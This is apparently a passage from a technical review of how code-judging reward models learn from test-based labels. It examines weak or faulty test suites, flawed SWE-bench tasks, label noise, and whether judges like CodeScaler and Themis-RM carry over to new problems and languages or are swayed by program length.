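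Take a task that asks for the largest number in a non-empty list, and this program:

```python
def largest(numbers):
    best = 0
    for x in numbers:
        if x > best:
            best = x
    return best
```

Suppose the tests are the lists [3, 1, 2], [5] and [2, 9, 4]. The program returns 3, 5 and 9, so it is labeled a pass. But for [-4, -2] it returns 0 instead of -2. The three tests run every line and take both branches of the `if`, so a coverage report would show no gap.

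Suppose the training data contains 1,000 programs with this kind of mistake, and only 100 of them come with a test that uses negative numbers. The other 900 pass, so the ideal score is 0.9. A judge that gives this score may well have found the bug and learned that it seldom affects the label. If no test used negative numbers, the ideal score would be 1, the same as for a correct program, and finding the bug would not help the judge predict the label.

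Tests that miss bugs affect a scalar reward model differently, because it learns from pairs of programs. If the tests are never wrong, a correct program passes all of them. A buggy program can tie with it but can't do better, and ties produce no training pairs. The model may therefore never learn that the bug matters, but no pair trains it to score the buggy program above a correct one. That would require a wrong program to pass while a correct program for the same task fails.

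Real test suites have gaps like this too. Zhu and colleagues describe a synthetic problem that allows n up to 30, but its tests stop at 9, which is too small to separate a fast program from a slow one. A program that tries the possible arrangements one by one passes every test. It follows roughly 33,000 paths when n is 9, but more than 10¹⁷ when n is 30, where it would never finish in time. The procedure that generated the tests relies on several model-written solutions agreeing on the outputs, and Zhu and colleagues suspect that it discarded the larger cases because the solutions disagreed.

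### Tests for competition problems

Two rates describe how good a set of tests is. As *AetherCode* (2025) defines them:

true positive rate = correct programs that pass / all correct programs

true negative rate = wrong programs that fail / all wrong programs

A low true positive rate mainly means that some tests are wrong, and a low true negative rate mainly means that the tests cover too little. *CodeContests+* (2025) estimated both rates for competition problems, using up to 100 correct and 100 incorrect submissions per problem. Venkatkrishna and colleagues took their problems from this collection, which has about 25 synthetic tests per problem, and kept only those with both rates above 0.9.

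When most programs are wrong, many of those that pass that filter can be wrong too. Suppose both rates are exactly 0.9 and a generator writes nine wrong programs for every correct one. Out of 1,000 programs, 90 of the 100 correct ones pass, and so do 90 of the 900 wrong ones, so half of the programs labelled as correct are wrong. If half of all the programs were correct, one in ten of those labelled as correct would be wrong.

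This is close to a worst case. Many of the problems probably have rates well above the cut-off, and a weak model's mistakes may be easier to catch than those in the submissions used to estimate the rates. Hidden bugs also matter less in the lists that Venkatkrishna and colleagues trained on, because every wrong program in them failed at least half of its tests. A program labelled as correct is probably still the best one on its list, even if it has a hidden bug.

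Adding tests doesn't solve the problem by itself. *CodeContests-O* (2026) reports that enlarged versions of the CodeContests+ tests raised the true negative rate to 89.35% but did not keep the true positive rate high. *AetherCode* combined generated tests with expert curation and reached 100% on both rates, but only on the solutions its developers had collected.

New synthetic problems have no official solution to supply the expected outputs. *X-Coder* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) chooses each output by a vote among several model-written solutions. In a check on 500 existing problems with known answers, 5.27% of the outputs were wrong when eight solutions voted. If a label requires passing every test, one wrong output is enough to fail every correct program. With 20 tests per problem and independent errors at this rate, about two-thirds of the problems would have at least one wrong output.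 The errors probably cluster on hard problems, so the real share should be lower. In a manual check of 150 synthetic tasks, Wu, Li and colleagues found the voted outputs correct for 87.3%. Nearly all of the errors came from tests with an empty expected output, and they added a filter to remove those tests.

### Tests taken from real software

The labels for models that judge coding agents often come from tests that developers wrote for another purpose. The benchmark SWE-bench and Pan and colleagues' SWE-Gym training tasks pair each issue from a public project with the tests that came with its fix. The developer wrote those tests to check one particular solution, so a different correct solution can fail them.

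OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two examples of tests that can reject a correct fix. In one task, the tests import a function named `get_annotation`, which the issue never mentions, so a correct fix fails unless it uses that name. In another, the developer had fixed three issues at once. The task describes one of them, but the tests check all three.

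OpenAI had engineers review 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the reviewed tasks, the tests demanded particular implementation details, and in 18.8% they checked behaviour missing from the description. One of OpenAI's models had failed to solve these 138 tasks reliably, so the share of flawed tasks in the whole benchmark is probably lower. Even if every other task is sound, though, the 82 flawed tasks make up 16% of the benchmark. Epoch AI, a research organisation, puts the share at 5% to 10%. In a later audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark of the same kind, are broken.

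The audit of SWE-Gym is the most relevant to judges, because Pan and colleagues built SWE-Gym to train judges as well as agents. In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) had two language models compare every check in the tests with the issue. When either model flagged a check as possibly too strict, coding agents wrote different fixes that still followed the issue and ran the tests on them. A task counted as flawed if such a fix failed and the models judged it a reasonable reading of the issue. Of 2,001 tasks, 1,091 (55%) were flawed. The models may have been too generous about what was reasonable, since two human reviewers both agreed with them on 33 of 45 suspect checks.

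The tasks that looked hardest were often flawed. A 9-billion-parameter model attempted each task in a sample of the original tasks eight times. Of the tasks it never solved, 74% were flawed, compared with 20% of those it sometimes solved. For one task, adding a sentence to the issue raised the number of successful attempts from zero to seven out of eight.

These errors could mislead a yes/no judge and a judge trained on pairs in different ways. A yes/no judge trained on every attempt sees many correct attempts marked as failures on the flawed tasks, so training pushes it to give lower scores to any attempt at a task that looks hard. A judge trained on pairs learns nothing from a task that no attempt passed. But it learns from flawed tasks with mixed results, where the winning patch may have passed only because it happened to use the developer's function name. That would teach the judge to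 prefer patches that resemble the original fix. The judge may also have memorized that fix, since OpenAI found that leading models could reproduce some of the SWE-bench Verified fixes from memory.

Some wrong patches also pass. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) points out that the benchmark runs only the test files that the developer changed along with the fix, so it can miss damage elsewhere. For *SWE-ABS* (2026), Yu, Cao and colleagues wrote stronger tests for SWE-bench Verified and ran them on 11,041 patches that had passed the original ones, and 2,184 (19.78%) failed. In one task, a program had to convert a database password to text before using it, but the original test only tried a password that was already text. Twenty-five patches without the conversion passed, so a judge trained on those labels would have 25 examples in which omitting it did not affect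 the result.

Stronger tests can be too strict as well. Yu and colleagues had to correct their new tests for 53 of the 500 tasks because they were tied to details of the reference fix. It is also often unclear whether a patch is wrong. Wu, Feng and colleagues summarise an audit of 877 passing patches, of which 68 failed when the researchers ran all of the developers' tests. The researchers also compared each patch's behaviour with that of the reference fix and flagged 260 as suspicious. They examined 77 of these by hand and judged 22 incorrect and 4 correct, but couldn't decide about the other 51. Zhang, Xu and colleagues similarly found that, of 1,854 passing patches, 26.1% were wrong and another 37.3% were undetermined. In an older study that Wu, Feng and colleagues also cite, five professional developers assessed each of 189 patches, and all five agreed on only 62.4% of them.

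Developers also want more from a patch than correct behaviour. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of three projects reviewed AI and human patches without knowing which were which. (PRs, or pull requests, are proposed code changes.) The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches that their projects had merged. After adjusting for this, METR found that they would reject about half of the AI patches that passed the tests. A judge that perfectly predicted test results would therefore still be a poor guide to which patches a project would accept. Some rejections were for faulty behaviour and others for poor code quality, so the result doesn't mean that half of the patches were wrong.

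METR also offers some evidence that tests seldom fail a valid patch. Maintainers reviewed failing patches for 27 issues and found a valid patch for only one of those issues. The sample is small, but the result is hard to reconcile with the other audits, which found much higher rates of valid patches failing tests.

### Do cleaner labels make a better judge?

Zhu and colleagues ran two experiments with their judge, CodeScaler. In the first, they trained one judge on programs written for DeepCoder, a collection of problems whose official solutions pass all the tests. They trained another on programs written for KodCode, where a language model wrote both the tests and the solutions used to check them. They then used each judge to provide the reward for training a generator on a third set of problems.

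The generator trained with the DeepCoder judge solved more problems than the one trained with the KodCode judge on all three benchmarks: 15.95% against 11.58% on CodeForces, 30.75% against 28.19% on CodeContests, and 24.50% against 23.79% on LiveCodeBench. Better labels may be the reason, but the two datasets differ in their problems as well as their tests, and DeepCoder's problems may have been better preparation for these benchmarks. Isolating the effect of the labels would require labeling the same programs twice, with different tests.

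The second experiment did keep the problems the same. A program counted as a good example for one judge only if it passed every test, and for the other if its pass rate was above 0.7. The table gives the percentage of problems solved by generators trained with each judge.

| Benchmark | Passes every test | Pass rate above 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench | 24.80 | 24.20 |
| CodeContests | 33.94 | 35.04 |
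| MBPP | 75.90 | 71.09 |
| CodeForces | 19.61 | 21.44 |
| Average | 38.56 | 37.94 |

The strict rule scores 0.62 points higher on average, but it scores lower on two of the four benchmarks, and its lead comes from MBPP, a set of basic Python exercises. Without MBPP, the looser rule would lead 26.9 to 26.1. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) reports that MBPP has only about three tests per exercise, so passing them is fairly weak evidence that the code is correct. In best-of-8 selection, the strict rule was ahead on all four benchmarks, by less than one point on each.

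The looser rule accepts more programs with real errors, which is why Zhu and colleagues avoid it, but it helps when the tests are wrong. If one of 20 expected outputs is wrong, a correct program has a pass rate of 0.95, and the strict rule labels it a failure. DeepCoder's tests agree with official solutions, so the strict rule mislabels few correct programs there. It might mislabel more if models had chosen the expected outputs by vote.

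### Whether label noise averages out

A judge trained on enough varied data can learn to rank correct programs above wrong ones despite label errors, if the error rates are the same for every program. Suppose each wrong program passes with probability α and each correct program fails with probability β. The ideal score is then 1 − β for a correct program and α for a wrong one. With α = 0.2 and β = 0.1, the scores are 0.9 and 0.2. The judge is badly calibrated, but it ranks every correct program above every wrong one, as it would whenever α + β is less than 1.

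But the chances differ between programs. Suppose tests miss a certain bug 90% of the time, and a correct fix with an unexpected function name passes only 30% of the time. The scores that best predict the test results are then 0.9 for the buggy program and 0.3 for the correct one. More data of the same kind would only make the judge more certain of these scores. More varied tests help if they miss different things. In the `largest` example, a few tests with negative numbers lowered the buggy program's score from 1 to 0.9. But the judge then has to learn a small difference from a few examples, and it can't learn a difference that none of the tests reveal.

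Zhang makes a similar distinction about training generators. Earlier work found that training tolerates up to 15% random errors with little loss, but it drew those errors afresh on every attempt, whereas a weak test passes the same wrong program every time. Sampling more solutions doesn't always remove errors in model-written tests either. Wu, Li and colleagues found that splitting four votes between two models made outputs 2.64 percentage points more accurate than taking all four from one model, which suggests that solutions from the same model tend to share mistakes.

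Errors that don't average out may still do little harm. Zhang trained small generators on 250 MBPP tasks, using either the original tests or a much larger set with about 105 per task. After 400 steps, the generators trained with the larger set scored only 0.20 percentage points higher on new problems. Zhang, Xu and colleagues trained a larger model and found that replacing the original tasks with audited ones raised scores on two benchmarks by 2.4 and 2.7 points, but adding tests to catch wrong patches made no detectable difference. *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025), by contrast, reports that both kinds of error can make training settle on a poor result or collapse.

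These experiments trained models to write code, so they are only indirect evidence about models that judge it. A generator can improve even if it is sometimes rewarded for a wrong program, because it still learns from all the other programs. A judge, however, is most useful when it can recognise the wrong programs that tests miss.

To test this directly, researchers would train three judges from the same model on the same programs. The first would get labels from thin tests, the second from thorough tests, and the third from thorough tests with labels flipped at random at the thin tests' error rate. The researchers would then pair correct programs with wrong ones that pass the thin tests, all for new problems, and measure how often each judge prefers the correct program. If errors average out, the first judge should catch up with the second as the training data grows. If only the third catches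 up, the first has learned to accept the kinds of errors its tests miss. People would have to check the programs used for this comparison, because thorough tests also mislabel some programs. When Zhang audited 2,821 cases in which a program had earned a reward from the original MBPP tests but failed the larger set, the program was definitely wrong in only 47.57% of them.

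## Accuracy on new problems, languages and benchmarks

A model that has learned how programs behave should stay accurate on problems, languages and authors not in its training data, but a model that relies on shortcuts may stay accurate too. For example, if failed attempts at contest problems look alike in every contest, a model that has learned only to recognize that look will also do well on a new contest. The less the patterns in the training programs hold in the new ones, the stronger the evidence that an accurate model has learned to judge correctness.

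Most of these tests use scalar reward models that score short, self-contained programs, and three families of such judges appear in them repeatedly.

### Three families of judges

The first section described how Zeng and colleagues trained their judge, AceCodeRM. Zhu and colleagues released CodeScaler in February 2026. In May, *Themis* (Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš, 2026) introduced Themis-RM, a family of judges for code in eight languages.

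| | AceCodeRM | CodeScaler | Themis-RM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 7 and 32 billion | 1.7, 4 and 8 billion | 0.6 to 32 billion |
| Starting model | Qwen2.5-Coder-Instruct | SkyworkRM, a reward model built on Qwen3 | Qwen3 |
| Training pairs | about 300,000 | 52,574, plus mismatched programs | about 354,000, after 110,000 general ones |
| The better program | passes over 80% of tests and leads by over 40 points | passes every test | is usually the improved version of a file, or the one without a planted bug |

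CodeScaler is the most useful of the three for this question because Zhu and colleagues built it from SkyworkRM, a general-purpose reward model that already scored answers of every kind, including code. They trained SkyworkRM further on pairs labelled by tests, so comparing the two models at the same size shows what those labels added.

The pairs came from a Qwen3 model that was being trained to program by reinforcement learning on the 24,000 DeepCoder problems. It wrote eight programs per problem. Zhu and colleagues discarded everything from the first 100 of 250 training steps. They added programs written for other problems as bad examples, at a ratio of about 30%.

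Themis-RM shows how far a judge can get with few test results, because tests supplied the correctness labels for only about 3% of its pairs. About 127,000 pairs are two versions of a GitHub file, before and after a developer changed it. Another 77,000 come from code search data, and in 55,000 a language model inserted a bug into a working program. Many of the pairs concern speed, memory use, readability or security rather than correctness.

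### CodeScaler on familiar problems

Zhu and colleagues' main evidence that CodeScaler recognises correct code comes from programs that Qwen3-8B-Base generated while being trained on DeepCoder. CodeScaler's AUC on these programs was 0.879. Correct programs scored 10.94 on average and incorrect ones 3.77. In each group of attempts at the same problem, the highest-scoring program was correct 79.8% of the time.

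These are good results, but they are weak evidence of transfer. CodeScaler was trained on programs that the same model had written for the same problems. Zhu and colleagues do not mention setting any problems aside for this test, so the training data probably included labelled solutions to many of the test problems, and may have included some of the same programs. CodeScaler could therefore recognise a correct program by its similarity to a solution in the training data, without working out what the program does.

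Problem difficulty can also inflate the AUC. Zhu and colleagues describe the pairs behind it as random and don't say whether both programs in a pair answer the same problem. The 79.8% success rate avoids this, since every program in a group answers one problem, but it is hard to interpret without a baseline. If three-quarters of the programs in a typical group were correct, picking at random would succeed 75% of the time, so 79.8% would be much more impressive if only a quarter were correct. Zhu and colleagues don't report the share of correct programs or the number of groups in which all eight passed, where any choice is right.

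They also call the scores well calibrated, but AUC and top-1 accuracy depend only on the order of the scores, so neither measures calibration.

One test did use held-out examples. Zhu and colleagues trained one version of the judge without mismatched programs and two with them added, at ratios of 30% and 50%, then tested all three on a set that included such mismatches. The AUC was 0.911 without them and 0.990 with either amount. The 0.990 is not a better result than 0.879, because a sorting program offered as the answer to a question about graphs is much easier to reject than a near miss.

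The version that had never trained on mismatches still gave them an average score of −6.87, more than 15 points below the correct programs, so it was comparing the code with the task to some degree. It could have done this without assessing the program's behaviour, by checking whether the program handles the kind of input that the problem mentions.

### New problems and new generators

Best-of-N selection on separate benchmarks is a fairer test. Zhu and colleagues had ReasonFlux-Coder-7B, a different coding model, write eight programs for each problem in four benchmarks, and each reward model picked one. Averaged over the four benchmarks, CodeScaler's choices solved 44.2% of problems, SkyworkRM's 41.2% and AceCodeRM's 40.5%. CodeScaler scored 42.9% in another of their experiments, so training on execution labels added roughly two to three points over SkyworkRM, which had no such training.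 The 4-billion-parameter and 1.7-billion-parameter versions of CodeScaler reached 39.8% and 38.2%, below the 8-billion-parameter SkyworkRM.

LiveCodeBench offers the best protection against overlap between training and test problems. DeepCoder contains LiveCodeBench problems up to July 2024, and Zhu and colleagues tested only on later ones. CodeScaler's choices solved 41.3% of them and SkyworkRM's 37.7%, apparently in the same setup. Qwen3's original training may have included some of these problems, but both judges are built on Qwen3, so this shouldn't favour either. Zhu and colleagues describe no check for overlap on the other three benchmarks, and competition problems are often copied between collections.

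They also tried generators from outside the Qwen family, on 239 of the easier problems in CodeContests.

| Generator | One attempt | SkyworkRM | AceCodeRM | CodeScaler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 18.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% | 25.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.9% | 19.7% | 20.1% | 21.8% |

CodeScaler leads SkyworkRM by eight problems for the first generator and five for the second. It leads AceCodeRM by three and four. These differences are small, but CodeScaler is ahead in all four comparisons, which is some evidence that it has learned more than the quirks of the model that wrote its training programs. By contrast, the early rankers of Inala and colleagues lost accuracy when the generator changed.

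### New languages

CodeScaler was trained on Python programs. Zhu and colleagues tested it on programs that Qwen3-8B wrote for HumanEval-X, which has the same 164 basic exercises in five languages. They base their claim that the judge "implicitly models functional correctness" on this experiment.

| Language | One attempt | SkyworkRM, best of 8 | CodeScaler, best of 8 | Difference between judges |
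|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 30.7% | 34.1% | 34.8% | 0.7 |
| C++ | 28.0% | 32.9% | 33.2% | 0.3 |
| Java | 26.8% | 32.9% | 34.8% | 1.9 |
| JavaScript | 24.4% | 25.6% | 25.6% | 0.0 |
| Go | 21.4% | 24.4% | 25.0% | 0.6 |

CodeScaler and SkyworkRM both beat a single attempt in every language, CodeScaler by 1.2 to 8.0 points. SkyworkRM achieves 84% of CodeScaler's total improvement across the five languages without the execution labels. The two differ most in Java, by three exercises, and differ by one exercise each in Python and Go.

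This is weak evidence for or against a claim about functional correctness. The labels made almost no difference even in Python, the language they came from, so the benchmark could hardly have shown whether their benefit carries over to C++.

Paul and colleagues ran a much more sensitive test. For each problem, they collected 40 solutions in each of C++, Java and Python from a mix of open models. They ran all the solutions and measured the rank correlation between each judge's scores and the test results. Each cell below gives SkyworkRM first and CodeScaler second.

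| Size | C++ | Java | Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 0.22 → 0.40 | 0.21 → 0.41 | 0.24 → 0.41 |
| 4 billion | 0.37 → 0.43 | 0.36 → 0.42 | 0.37 → 0.42 |
| 8 billion | 0.38 → 0.44 | 0.37 → 0.45 | 0.39 → 0.44 |

Training on Python labels helped as much in C++ and Java as in Python, at every size, so what the judge learned was clearly not tied to Python syntax. All 40 programs answer the same problem, so difficulty can't explain the improvement. This is considerably better evidence for Zhu and colleagues' claim than the evidence they present.

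The judge may still have learned something other than correctness. The 40 solutions came from several models of varying strength, and a judge that has learned how a strong model writes code could rank them quite well. Strong models presumably have a recognisable style in Java too. The problems also came from programming contests, like most of those in DeepCoder.

AceCodeRM's results in this test are hard to explain. The 7-billion-parameter version had correlations between −0.04 and 0.04, no better than random ordering. Yet in Zhu and colleagues' experiment on CodeContests, a closely related set of problems, it chose better programs than SkyworkRM for both generators. One of the two setups may not have suited it, perhaps because of how the input was formatted. Neither result should be given much weight until someone finds the cause.

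Paul and colleagues also trained judges on different languages, using 50,000 pairs each time. A judge trained only on Python pairs chose the better program in 86.0% of Python pairs, but in only 69.8% of C++ pairs and 69.5% of C# pairs. A judge trained on all eight languages scored 85.2%, 83.6% and 82.9% on the same three languages. Training on Java alone carried over better to C and C++, which, like Java, have fixed types, and training on Python alone carried over better to JavaScript and Ruby.

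So part of what these judges learn depends on the language. But the pairs covered efficiency, memory use, readability and security as well as correctness, and good practice in those other areas varies between languages. For example, freeing memory by hand matters in C but rarely comes up in Python. The gap for correctness alone could therefore be smaller.

### Length and the errors CodeScaler makes

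Zhu and colleagues looked for a pattern in CodeScaler's mistakes, again using the programs from DeepCoder. They kept only the groups in which some programs passed their tests and some failed. In 347 groups, the highest-scoring program had failed, which they called a false positive. In 166, the lowest-scoring program had passed, which they called a false negative.

The false positives were 28% longer than the true positives (top-scoring programs that were correct). They contained 37% more algorithmic keywords, and their accompanying written reasoning was 38% longer. The false negatives were half as long as the true negatives (bottom-scoring programs that were wrong), and were more often divided into several functions (by 32%) and more often recursive (by 18%). Zhu and colleagues conclude that the judge relies in part on length and keyword density, and that it scores short, well-organised solutions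 too low.

That may be right, but they did not control for problem difficulty, which could produce much of the same pattern. Each group supplies one top-scoring program, so the false positives and the true positives come from different problems. Hard problems need longer programs and also give the judge more chances to be wrong.

Suppose a judge pays no attention to length at all. It scores attempts at 100 easy problems, where every program has 400 characters, and 100 hard ones, where every program has 800. Its top choice is correct for 90 of the easy problems and 60 of the hard ones. Then

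- the 150 true positives have an average length of (90 × 400 + 60 × 800) / 150 = 560 characters,
- the 50 false positives have an average length of (10 × 400 + 40 × 800) / 50 = 720 characters.

The false positives are 29% longer, almost exactly what Zhu and colleagues found, even though length had no effect on any score. A similar difference appears among the negatives, because the lowest-scoring program is more likely to be correct when nearly every attempt at the problem is correct. If the lowest-scoring program is correct for 40 of the easy problems and 5 of the hard ones, the true negatives are 45% longer than the false negatives. In Zhu and colleagues' data they were twice as long, which would require a wider spread of program lengths or some real bias.

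The longer written reasoning also points to harder problems, since models tend to reason for longer about them. According to Zhu and colleagues, CodeScaler scores only the code taken from a response, so the reasoning could not have swayed the judge. The keyword figure adds little to the figure for program length, because programs that are 28% longer and contain 37% more keywords have a keyword density only 7% higher.

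Their one worked example is more telling than these averages because both programs attempt the same problem. Given a row of black and white balls, the task is to count the swaps of neighbouring balls needed to move all the black ones to the right. The judge gave a correct program of 278 characters a score of 3.97. It gave 7.53 to a wrong program of 661 characters, which has a comment on nearly every step but counts the swaps needed to move the black balls to the left. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, that gap means the judge assigned a 97% probability to the wrong program being the better one.

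One would expect this kind of mistake from a judge that recognises the right sort of algorithm and rewards thorough presentation but doesn't check the direction of the loop. Zhu and colleagues chose the example to illustrate their conclusion, so it can't show how common such cases are. One could find out from their data by comparing each failed program that ranked first with the correct programs it beat on the same problem, and counting how often the failed one was longer.

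### RM-Bench and the style of an answer

RM-Bench, a 2025 benchmark by Liu, Yao and colleagues, is designed to control for presentation. Its questions cover chat, mathematics, code and safety. Each has a right answer and a subtly wrong one, both written in three styles: brief, detailed, and detailed with formatting such as headings and lists. Pairing every right version with every wrong version gives nine comparisons. In three "normal" comparisons, both answers have the same style. The right answer has the more elaborate style in three "easy" comparisons, and the wrong answer does in three "hard" ones.

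A judge that always chose the more elaborate answer would score 100% on the easy comparisons, 50% on the normal ones and 0% on the hard ones. Its average would be 50%, the same as guessing, so favoring elaborate answers can't raise the overall score.

On the code questions, CodeScaler scored 76.9% and SkyworkRM 73.6%. AceCodeRM scored 66.9% with 7 billion parameters and 72.1% with 32 billion. CodeScaler also improved on SkyworkRM in chat, from 80.6% to 83.0%, and in mathematics, from 75.0% to 79.9%. Zhu and colleagues infer that learning to judge code improves a model's judgment in general.

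The split by style suggests a more specific explanation, that training on test results, which don't depend on presentation, weakened SkyworkRM's existing preference for elaborate answers. Over all four subjects, CodeScaler gained most on hard comparisons, where the wrong answer is elaborate. It gained 4.8 points on those, 2.4 on normal comparisons and 0.7 on easy ones. The drop in accuracy from normal to hard comparisons shrank at every model size, from 27.8 points to 21.7 for the smallest, from 20.6 to 17.3 for the middle one, and from 18.5 to 16.1 for the largest.

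This counts in favour of execution labels. It would also explain why the gain was larger in mathematics than in code, which would be odd if the judge had mainly learned to trace programs. But a drop of 16 points is still large. RM-Bench also varies the style of the whole answer, including any explanation around the code, so we can't tell from this result whether a judge favours longer code.

### Themis-CodeRewardBench and small edits

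Paul and colleagues built their benchmark partly because they think existing ones, including RM-Bench, rely too heavily on a few old and simple sets of problems. Theirs has 8,866 pairs in eight languages, of which 4,778 concern functional correctness. Most of these 4,778 pairs consist of a program and its corrected version, so the two usually share an author, a layout and most of their variable names. When they do, a judge can't succeed through shortcuts such as recognising a strong model's style.

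The table gives the percentage of pairs in which each judge scored the better program higher. Guessing would give 50%.

| Source of the pairs | Pairs | AceCodeRM 7B | SkyworkRM 8B | CodeScaler 8B | Themis-RM 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RunBugRun: contest entries and their fixes | 2,430 | 80.7 | 84.9 | 85.6 | 89.5 |
| Bug fixes from GitHub | 825 | 65.1 | 77.5 | 75.9 | 89.3 |
| DebugEval: LeetCode solutions and their fixes | 724 | 95.9 | 97.5 | 97.5 | 97.2 |
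| HumanEvalPack: bugs planted by hand | 628 | 96.2 | 98.9 | 99.0 | 98.6 |
| MDEval: bugs annotated by hand | 134 | 91.8 | 94.8 | 94.8 | 94.0 |
| MBPP: programs that pass most tests | 37 | 59.5 | 37.8 | 43.2 | 62.2 |
| All | 4,778 | 82.5 | 87.3 | 87.4 | 91.8 |

The high scores on planted bugs are evidence that these judges respond to more than surface features. In HumanEvalPack, someone took a working solution and broke it, often with a small change, and every judge in the table identifies the broken version at least 96% of the time. A preference for long or tidy code wouldn't produce a score close to that. Memory may explain part of the result, because the original HumanEval exercises have been public since 2021 and a judge could prefer the version it has seen before.

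But the execution labels contributed almost nothing to this. Out of 4,778 pairs, CodeScaler got eight more right than SkyworkRM. The labels made the smaller judges slightly worse here, though they helped at every size on RM-Bench.

| Size | RM-Bench code: SkyworkRM → CodeScaler | Themis correctness: SkyworkRM → CodeScaler |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 72.3 → 73.1 | 82.4 → 80.9 |
| 4 billion | 74.4 → 76.3 | 86.4 → 85.6 |
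| 8 billion | 73.6 → 76.9 | 87.3 → 87.4 |

On the GitHub fixes, CodeScaler did worse than SkyworkRM at all three sizes, by 1.6 to 2.4 points. Together with the ranking experiment, this suggests that CodeScaler's gains from its labels carry over to other contest programs written by models, including those in other languages, but not to small corrections in code written by people. A judge that had got better at following what code does should have improved on both.

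The 32-billion-parameter version of AceCodeRM scored 97.9% on HumanEvalPack but 43.2% on the GitHub fixes, where it gave the higher score to the developer's original code more often than to the repaired version.

Nobody ran tests on the GitHub pairs, though. Paul and colleagues took single-file changes from merged pull requests and kept those that several language models agreed had one clear purpose. A model then wrote a task description for each pair, with instructions to make both versions equally plausible answers. The description therefore may not show which version is correct, in which case the judge has to recognise the repaired file by other means.

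Themis-RM appears to be the best judge in the table. It got 207 more pairs right than CodeScaler, but 206 of those come from RunBugRun and GitHub, and Themis-RM had trained on other pairs from both sources. Paul and colleagues took the GitHub training pairs only from older changes in separate projects, so Themis-RM can't have memorised the answers, but it could have learned what a file tends to look like after a developer has improved it. On DebugEval, HumanEvalPack and MDEval, it did very slightly worse than CodeScaler and SkyworkRM.

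The MBPP row would be the most relevant to execution labels, because its wrong programs pass most of their tests. CodeScaler chose correctly in 16 of 37 pairs and Themis-RM in 23, but 37 pairs are too few to distinguish either result from guessing.

Much of this ability may come from something other than correctness labels. In another experiment, Paul and colleagues trained versions of the 8-billion-parameter judge, each on pairs for a single quality. The version trained on correctness scored 90.3% on the correctness pairs, compared with 78.7% for the version trained only on security and 76.6% for the one trained only on readability.

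There are two plausible explanations. The underlying Qwen3 model may already know much about which code works, so that almost any training in choosing better code brings out that knowledge. SkyworkRM's 87.3% supports this. Or the training pairs may overlap in content, since, as Paul and colleagues point out, developers who tidy a file often fix a bug at the same time. In either case, a high score on this benchmark doesn't mean that a judge learned correctness from its labels.

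### What the benchmarks leave uncontrolled

Neither benchmark holds code length constant. RM-Bench balances how elaborate the answers are, and the pairs in Themis-CodeRewardBench are mostly close in length because one program is an edit of the other. But a fix often adds code, such as a check for an empty list, so the correct program may tend to be slightly longer. Paul and colleagues don't report how many pairs a judge would get right by always choosing the longer program, though counting them would take minutes.

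The gap extends beyond these two benchmarks. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) reviews 628 studies of ways to make AI-written code more readable, efficient or secure. Kadam cites work on general text in which improvements in reward came largely from longer responses, and notes that nobody had studied this effect directly on code quality. Kadam recommends controlling for length and presentation in studies that use a language model as a judge.

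The review also describes a study of 787,562 pairs of functions written by people and by AI, in which measures of code complexity carried little information once the researchers accounted for size. Controlling for program length could similarly lower CodeScaler's AUC of 0.879, but Zhu and colleagues don't report the AUC for programs of equal length.

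## Whether size and reasoning before the verdict change what is learned

Most of the transfer tests used scalar reward models, which read a program only once. A larger judge, or one that reasons before its verdict, can use more computation to work out what the program does. If it does so, the benefit should be clearest when the candidate programs look alike and differ mainly in what they do.

Venkatkrishna and colleagues built Aletheia partly to measure whether size and reasoning before the verdict change what a judge learns. They trained judges of three sizes on the same lists of programs, with different amounts of reasoning, and tested them on unseen problems.

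### How Aletheia works

The training set has 50,000 lists of programs for 1,247 contest problems. Each list has one fully correct program and one to four that pass at most half of their tests, and one small model of 6.7 to 9 billion parameters wrote all the programs in that list. The prompt states that exactly one program is completely correct, so the judge can choose by elimination and never has to decide whether a program is correct without comparing it to others.

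Three test sets, each with 3,000 lists, change one thing at a time:

- **Held-out problems.** The lists are of the same kind as in training, but come from 456 new problems.
- **Stronger generators.** Larger models from the same four families, with 27 to 70 billion parameters, wrote the programs. The wrong ones still pass at most half of their tests.
- **Near-correct rivals.** The small models wrote the programs again, but each wrong one passes 70% to 90% of its tests.

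The fourth set contains the deliberately misleading programs. On all four sets, guessing is right 32.08% of the time. Each judge answered 16 times per list, and its score is the share of answers that named the correct program. An answer with no readable verdict counts as wrong, which affects the results.

### Why near-correct rivals are a sharp test

The earlier `largest` program, which returns 0 for a list of negative numbers, is an example of a near-correct rival. If 5 of its 25 tests used such lists, it would pass 80% of the tests. A correct version could differ in only one line, with `best = numbers[0]` instead of `best = 0`. Because the two programs have the same layout and names and almost the same length, a judge has to think of a list like [-4, -2] and work out what each program returns to choose between them.

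A program that passes 70% of its tests must run, read its input properly and use roughly the right method. A judge therefore can't reject it for being unfinished or for crashing on every input, as it often could in training. The programs in these lists are also shorter than those in the held-out lists, at 186 tokens on average against 236, and more alike. Venkatkrishna and colleagues used a model to turn each program into a vector, and found an average similarity within a list of 0.93, compared with 0.89 for the held-out lists.

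The test doesn't remove every shortcut. The correct program may tend to be slightly longer, as with the bug fixes in Themis-CodeRewardBench. Some programs labeled incorrect may fail only because they are too slow on the largest inputs. A judge could notice a slow method without tracing the code, though that is still a judgment about correctness. Other programs labeled incorrect may actually be correct but have failed a faulty test case, so no judge could score 100%.

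### What size and reasoning added

The table shows the percentage of answers that named the correct program. The "short" judges write a brief analysis before the verdict. The others write long reasoning, limited to about 4,000 or 16,000 tokens during training. Venkatkrishna and colleagues also trained judges with a limit of 8,000.

| Parameters | Reasoning | Held-out | Stronger generators | Near-correct |
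|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | short | 38.8 | 40.5 | 31.2 |
| 1.5 billion | 4,000 | 42.7 | 40.7 | 36.3 |
| 1.5 billion | 16,000 | 49.6 | 46.1 | 40.7 |
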